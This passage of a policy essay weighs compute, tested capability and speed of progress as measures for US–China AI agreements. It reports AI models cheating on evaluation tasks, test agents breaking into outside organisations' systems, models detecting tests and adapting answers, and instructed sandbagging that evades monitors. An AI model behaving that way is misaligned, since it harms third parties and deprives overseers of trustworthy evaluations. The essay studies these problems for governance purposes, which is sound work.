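
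The standard formula also leaves out the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, so any agreement would have to specify how to count them. California's law and the draft agreement both count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds. Outsiders would find the total hard to check, because companies publish little about how much compute they use at this stage.

Training compute does not measure how many copies of a model are running. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If each copy needed eight chips, a data centre that trained a model on 100,000 chips could then run 12,500 copies at once. For a government that wants thousands of automated programmers or analysts, the number of copies could matter as much as the quality of the model. OpenAI's proposed measure of national inference compute would reflect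 the number of copies.

A breach is also hard to undo because models can be copied. The parameters of the largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte, and Barnett writes that no one has solved the problem of proving to another government that every copy is gone. A training cap therefore works only if it takes effect before anyone trains the dangerous model. After that, inspectors would have to control every cluster large enough to run it.

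Finally, a developer might split a run across many small sites. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* presents the record as reassuring because the largest successful run of this kind has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. Whether it is reassuring depends on the cap. If a leading model takes 10^26 FLOP, 0.1 percent is 10^23 FLOP, which is far below the American reporting thresholds but ten times the level at which the draft agreement requires approval.

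### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these objections. Daley recommends training compute as an early warning, but does not regard it as a permanent stand-in for capability. The article considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size, without capping what either could train.

A compute threshold can be less precise when it selects training runs for review than when it limits their size. If officials examine ten large runs and only two worry them, they have wasted some effort on the other eight. Missing a dangerous run would be worse, so they could set the threshold low and accept more false alarms. They could also revise it as training methods improved, without claiming that any particular number of operations was safe.

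This is a good defence of laws like California's, which need a simple way to identify the companies with the largest models. It does not make compute a measure of sufficiency, because officials would still have to test those models and decide how much capability was too much.

Even a warning system requires both countries to want it. Daley expects reciprocal warning to appeal to them if neither believes a small lead will last. If the country in front thinks its lead could become permanent, it has little reason to let its rival know how close it is.

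### Counting chips and checking their use

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are computing. Much of the work of locating the chips requires no new technology. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes this method, with satellite images and electricity use as additional checks.

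Smuggled chips are the main gap. Barnett warns that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, even if inspectors can account for most of the world's supply. Ten thousand missing H100s would be a very small share of that supply, but at half their maximum speed they could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 28 hours.

By the same arithmetic, annual or even monthly visits to declared data centres could easily miss a prohibited run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if governments gave them access. The AI Frontiers commentary proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading companies, with access to internal messages, code and computing logs, but neither government has agreed to this.

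Chips could also report their own location. In one method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

The US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that could require such a system. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, reported in November that Nvidia's staff had privately said chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm the account.

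The Chip Security Act might not lead to on-chip reporting even if it passed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee approved in March would also allow periodic audits. The bill would give the government up to a year to impose a requirement on exported chips. A treaty would also need on-chip reporting for chips used domestically.

Knowing a chip's location does not show whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. Engineers are developing ways to check this, including recomputation, in which inspectors record a data centre's network traffic, repeat a sample of the declared work on equipment they trust, and compare the results. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, reports that in mid-2026 Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips,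 and the start-up Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring.

These are still prototypes. Barnett argues that monitoring must withstand attacks by a state, and AI Frontiers' commentary accepts that tools that protect commercial secrets cannot yet do so. A government that owned the chips could physically extract their security keys or use lasers to alter their data. In late 2026, counting chips and stationing inspectors were feasible with permission, location reporting was technically plausible but contested, and automatic checks on how chips are used were not ready for a treaty.

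Human inspectors could begin sooner, but they would see more. AI Frontiers' commentary plays down this risk because foreign intelligence services can already steal much of what AI companies know. Daley takes the risk more seriously. Records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work, and better AI would let a rival infer more from the same records. Governments that fear this could restrict access, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead to demands for closer inspection.

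Technical tests can estimate what size of hidden training run inspectors would catch, and how soon, but governments would have to decide how much risk of cheating to accept. Daley compares this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from the science of detecting explosions. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

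## Tested capability as the measure

Officials could test an AI system directly to find out what it can do. A capability evaluation picks up the effects of better algorithms, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning, which a measure of training compute misses. But testers need a model to test, so evaluations give later warning than chip counts do. The result also depends on which tools the testers provide, how many attempts they allow and sometimes whether the model can detect that it is being tested.

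### How a laboratory writes a threshold

The leading AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger, the company works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the models it released in November, lists separate biology evaluations for each threshold.

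The table summarises the thresholds for cyber attack. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and an *exploit* is a way of using a flaw to break in.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards before releasing it or using it widely inside the company |
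| Critical | Find zero-days and build working exploits for them in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

The framework does not specify how many systems count as "many". A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

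One model has crossed the Critical threshold for cyber attack. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for its next model, Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI's staff suspected that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so they built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

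Experts then set Astra against a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it escaped the protected area that is supposed to contain malicious code. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Success against one browser and one operating system makes it likely that the model could break into many others, but that inference was a judgement.

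OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, after AI agents taking a cyber test broke into another organisation's systems. It held back some larger training runs until 28 August. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks, added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's general release on 3 September, two days after the company declared it Critical.

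The threshold therefore changed the conditions of release without capping capability. This is consistent with the framework, which allows development to continue once safeguards are in place. An agreed ceiling would have to limit capability itself, because OpenAI's safeguards restrain its customers and the model, while a rival government would worry about what the US government could do with a version that had no safeguards.

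The thresholds also may not keep the same meaning over time. Some refer to a fixed date. The High threshold for biology, for example, compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, so it does not change as ordinary tools improve. The cyber threshold has no fixed date, and what counts as "hardened" depends on how good defences are at the time. If defenders used Astra to remove most of the flaws in their software, Astra might later fall below the Critical level without having changed.

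### The time horizon

Other measures try to capture ability more generally. METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a *time horizon* for many of them. This is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

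chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, meaning the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on four-hour tasks and 20 percent of the time on 64-hour tasks. It reaches 99 percent only on tasks of under ten minutes.

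The table gives some of the results at 50 percent success. The figures for Claude models come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which draws on METR's measurements, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2.3 hours |
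| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or more than 270 hours |

The last two rows show where the measure stopped working. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, so a single success or failure can change the estimate a lot.

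GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 if it left them out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a treaty had limited models to a horizon of 48 hours, Sol would have been legal only under the first scoring rule.

METR also warns against reading too much into a horizon. It is not the length of time a model can work unsupervised. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who knew it well would usually be faster. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even for software, success rates vary widely among tasks near the 50 percent horizon. On tasks close to its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results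 on the rest.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, tend to *saturate* within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale, so that newer, harder benchmarks can measure the best models once older ones saturate.

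The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical model behind it, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The expected score is roughly:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI uses models tested on two benchmarks to relate the difficulty of one to the other, so it can compare models that never took the same test.

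Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1. A model at 150 would be expected to score 50 percent, and one at 158 would be expected to score 69 percent. At the top of the range, a rise from 180 to 188 would add less than three percentage points, although the capability gain is also eight points.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, one of the smaller models of August 2025, scores about 142. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. ECI scores are useful for ranking models but hard to use as limits. Epoch AI describes an ECI score on its own as abstract, and nobody has tied any score to a level of danger. Two models with the same score may also differ greatly in the ability that worries a rival, such as hacking. And because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, new test results can change the scores of old models, so a treaty would have to freeze the set of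 benchmarks, which would then saturate as models improved.

Saturation could mislead a government trying to judge when it has enough AI. Scores on a saturated test level off because the test has run out of hard tasks, but the benefit of a better model may still be growing.

Recently, cyber tests have very quickly become too easy for AI models. In June 2026, Epoch AI welcomed ExploitBench as one of the new tests because models had not yet saturated it, and Astra had a perfect score by the start of September. Another test, Zero Energy, comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy simulates a company network whose design has passed a security review and that has no deliberately planted way in.

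GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, completed all 12 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

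### From a score to a military effect

Even a good test of a model's hacking ability does not show how much damage a state could do with it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview started an argument about this in April 2026. The company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished the skill of finding flaws from that of exploiting them.

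The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests into a specialised version of its index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests that were almost saturated.

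The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. When Mythos Preview examined curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

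An attacker needs both skills, and the index mostly measured one of them. If finding flaws depends largely on spending, a country with last year's model and a bigger budget might find as many as a country with the newest model, and a ranking of models by test score would not show this.

Attackers also have to deal with defenders who respond. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the tests did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, according to a passage of AISI's paper quoted in a Hacker News discussion. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The later results on Zero Energy remove part of that doubt, because the Astra models had to find their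 own way into a carefully designed network. But a company network differs greatly from an air defence system whose operators expect an attack.

A deeper difference from the nuclear case is that an exploit works only until somebody repairs the flaw, while cities stay where they are. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws first. OpenAI reported Astra's two zero-days to the software's maintainers, and the exploits will stop working once the maintainers fix the flaws. A government that revealed some of its exploits to prove its strength would lose them in the same way. High cyber scores may make a rival cautious, but they do not guarantee a particular level of damage the way assured destruction did.

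The evidence is thinner for military planning. METR's longer tasks require a model to keep working towards a goal and recover from mistakes, but they have clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark. METR found that agents did worse on messier work. A campaign also requires commanders to learn from an opponent who is trying to mislead them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in it. Newer models may do better, but a commander with one chance to get a plan right would care more about a 99 percent success rate than a 50 percent one. METR does not report the 99 percent figure because measuring it would require many more tasks.

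### Why a rival might not believe the score

Even if two governments agreed on which ability to measure, each would have reasons to doubt the other's results. The first is that scores depend on how hard the testers tried. Drawing out the most a model can do is called *elicitation*, and the choices involved can change a score greatly. Among the cyber tests that Epoch AI collected, some count only the first attempt, while OpenAI's simulated-network tests count a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20 percent chance on each independent attempt would score 20 percent by the first rule and 97 percent by the second. Either rule might suit a military purpose. The second fits an attacker who can try repeatedly without alerting the defender, since that attacker needs only one success.

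Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one model that differed only in their safeguards. With one layer of safeguards disabled, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same test. A test of the public model would therefore be a poor measure of what the developer, or its government, could do with an unrestricted one.

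Models can also detect that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In a safety test, such a model may give the answers the testers hope for.

The worry in a capability test is *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when researchers instructed it to. A December 2025 AISI report found no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). But instructed sandbagging is still a serious concern for arms control, because a government that wanted to hide a capability could give the instruction.

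Reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works is becoming a less dependable way for inspectors to catch this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which AISI published in December, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

OpenAI's framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of a model's capability when testers cannot overcome sandbagging. A company can do that with its own model, but in a treaty each government would want the cautious estimate applied to the other side.

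A state's reasons to misrepresent its AI capability depend on how the test score will be used. It would want to look weaker than it is if it has agreed to a ceiling, or if a rival has threatened to act once it reaches a certain level. It would want to look stronger if it relies on AI to deter an attack. Tests are better at exposing exaggeration than concealment. A model that breaks into a network in a fairly run test has shown that it can, but one that fails may be weak, poorly equipped or deliberately underperforming. Capability tests are therefore more useful for showing that a state has enough capability to deter than for verifying that it is below an agreed ceiling.

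Inspectors could do the elicitation themselves, but they would need access to an unrestricted model. A rival government might see handing one over as much like handing over the weapon. Testing also carries its own dangers. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around the end of September, after tightening its controls.

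### The unpublished American threshold

The United States now has an official capability threshold, but other governments do not know what it is. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a classified way of testing models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

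A separate voluntary framework sets out how companies can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished it in early August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details and that it was unclear whether any foreign government would get early access to the models.

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit led to the release of 132 pages of records, but they disclosed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group that sued, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

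There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but they apply less to the threshold itself. Once a test is public, its answers can end up in the training data, which is why OpenAI had to replace ExploitBench. Cyber tests could also reveal which weaknesses American intelligence agencies know about. METR keeps many of its tasks private and still publishes its method and results, and the US government could similarly describe the capability level that concerns it without releasing the questions. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to rely on faith in institutions when verifiable evidence is possible.

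The American threshold determines which models a domestic review covers, so it isn't a threat against China. If a government wanted to use a secret threshold to deter a rival, some uncertainty might help, as in Mueller's argument for vague threats. Suppose the rival knows that one of its next ten steps will cross the threshold, and each is equally likely to be the one. The first step has a one-in-ten chance of crossing it. After five safe steps, the chance on the next one is one in five, and after eight it is one in two. If the rival would lose five times as much from intervention as it gains from a step, it should stop after about five. If the government had instead announced a threshold at the ninth step, the rival could safely have taken eight.

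The argument depends on the rival knowing which ability is dangerous and roughly where it stands. If the test is classified, the rival knows neither and might cross the threshold by accident. The other government would then have to either launch an attack its rival did not expect or fail to carry out its threat. A threat can be vague about the exact level and still deter, but the rival has to know what kind of progress to avoid.

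A secret threshold is even less useful as an agreed ceiling, because a government cannot deliberately comply with a limit it has not seen. Two governments could publish the limit and the scoring rules, and each could write half the questions and keep them secret until the day of the test. That would reduce the risk of either side training its models on the answers, but it would not stop a government from telling its model to fail.

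## Speed of progress as the measure

Governments could limit how fast the best AI systems improve, rather than how capable they may be. They would not first have to agree on which level of capability is dangerous, a question they cannot settle using training compute or test scores. In 2026 this idea became known as *pacing*, meaning deliberately developing frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) more slowly than possible.

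Supporters of pacing proposed it to allow more time to find and correct dangerous behaviour in one generation of models before the next arrived. A limit that provides this time might still do little to restrain two rival states.

### From a petition to a waiting period

Pacing gained support after a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents affected at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

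A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

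Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that the slowdown should begin. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable group of agents that behaved as OpenAI's had could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

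1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
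3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, taking account of how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Amodei specified that pacing means companies would continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm it. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

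The September essay contained no numerical speed limit. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the other four as risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, and capability thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei again rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

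The speed limit is a fixed waiting period after a company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, during which the company may not use that model to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment, during which the new model may still do safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

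A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. Suppose that each generation takes T days to develop, and that work on the next one cannot begin until the new model has waited w days. Progress then falls to this fraction of its former speed:

T / (T + w)

With a 60-day wait, a company that needs 180 days to develop each generation keeps 75 percent of its speed. If AI cuts the development time to 60 days, it keeps 50 percent, and at 20 days, 25 percent. The rule would therefore slow a runaway process the most, and nobody would have to revise it each year as they would a compute cap. But the actual slowdown would be smaller than these figures suggest, because a company can continue its research with the previous model while the new one waits.

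### Measuring speed

A waiting period limits speed indirectly. To limit it directly, or to find out whether a waiting period works, governments would have to measure it. The usual method is to plot models' scores on a capability index against time and compare the slopes of two periods:

speed-up = index points gained per year now / index points gained per year in the base period

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the speed of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They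 measured the rate of progress using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also plausible |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9× (95 percent interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
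| Scores when models from all developers are included | 1.4× |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

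Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected them, but readers have to trust its judgement.

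Acceleration is less apparent in the public record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models make the steeper trend clear. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A rival government without access to internal models could miss a doubling of speed for months.

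Anthropic's safety policy already contains a speed threshold, and Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

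The threshold has proved awkward to apply. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

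The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The result also depends on the base period. If Anthropic's true historical rate was 20 percent higher than the one METR used, the AECI speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. A company can respond by being cautious near the threshold, but two hostile governments would each have an incentive to choose the base period that favoured them.

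They would also have to specify what is speeding up. Both more training compute and better methods increase effective compute, and on a logarithmic scale their contributions add. Suppose the two used to contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast for the total rate to double, because (1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2. If methods used to supply two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

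Researchers must speed up even more. Cotra assumes that their labour and the compute for their experiments matter about equally, so doubling the rate of new methods takes four times the labour. By this reasoning, doubling overall progress would require researchers to work roughly four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times once the easier discoveries have been made. She calls these numbers very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up. A treaty that allowed "twice the old speed" would permit very different things depending on whether it meant the speed of models, methods or researchers.

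Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the scale. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, progress is steady when measured in doublings but accelerating when measured in hours, since going from 8 hours to 16 adds eight times as much as going from 1 to 2. An index like AECI avoids some of this problem, but the tests at its top end are close to saturation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and any error in the scores carries over into the slope.

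### What a speed limit does to a lead

Suppose two countries each gain one index point a month and the leader is six points ahead. The rival will reach the leader's present level in six months. If both halve their speed, the rival will need 12 months, but the leader will still be six points ahead.

The table extends the example to cases where the two countries move at different speeds. In every row, the leader starts six points ahead.

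| Case | Leader's speed (points a month) | Rival's speed (points a month) | Leader's advantage after 12 months | Time for rival to reach leader's starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, equal speeds | 1 | 1 | 6 points | 6 months |
| Both halve their speed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 points | 12 months |
| Only the leader halves its speed | 0.5 | 1 | None | 6 months |
| No limit, leader faster | 2 | 1 | 18 points | 6 months |
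| Both halve their speed, leader faster | 1 | 0.5 | 12 points | 12 months |
| Common limit of 1 point a month, leader faster before | 1 | 1 | 6 points | 6 months |

When the two countries start at equal speeds, a shared limit keeps the leader ahead. This suits the leader, which also gains time before the rival reaches any given level. The rival would be agreeing to stay behind for as long as the limit lasted. It would also be giving up any chance it believed it had to overtake soon or to close the gap with one good idea.

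A common speed limit is more attractive to the rival if the leader would otherwise pull away. Without a limit, the faster leader in the table triples its six-point advantage in a year. A limit of one point a month keeps the advantage at six points without slowing the rival. Recursive self-improvement makes it more likely that the leader would pull away. A rival that expects to fall further behind therefore has a reason to want a speed limit, but the leader has a reason to refuse one if it expects its advantage to compound.

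A limit on the speed of progress does not define how much capability is enough. If a dangerous level is 30 points away, progress at one point a month reaches it in 30 months, and progress at half that speed reaches it in 60. The extra 30 months may be valuable for safety research, but both countries still end up with the system they feared.

### Too weak, too vague or too helpful to China

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where humans lose control, waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days. He thinks even 84 days is generous, since it assumes Anthropic makes no progress while it waits.

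A more detailed calculation gives a shorter delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the rule in a model of self-improving AI built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because research continues with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one waiting.

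Amodei presents the 14-day wait, which Anthropic may lengthen, as a small first step. The longer wait in his proposed law would also bind competitors, so no company would fall behind by observing it. Häggström replies that a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Even if one rejects that argument, the proposed wait alone seems unlikely to achieve Amodei's aim. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, 60 days would provide about a third of the first extra year he hopes for. Other forecasting models might give a different figure, and Amodei's proposed safety thresholds could add delay.

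IFP objects that "pacing" could describe many different policies, and would define the term as an if-then rule. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, governments would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research into safety work, or into spreading the benefits of existing models.

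This makes the idea clearer, although IFP leaves the thresholds for later analysis. IFP also notes that paced development might still be much faster than progress is today, so two governments could sign a statement in favour of pacing and disagree about whether it required either of them to slow down.

Critics also argue that slowing down would let China win the AI race. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published in UnHerd, describes two ways to win: supplying the open-weight models on which everyone else builds, or reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances at both. People downloaded the Chinese open-weight model Qwen three billion times in six months. Inspections and the power to withdraw a model are also hard to apply to software that anyone can copy and modify.

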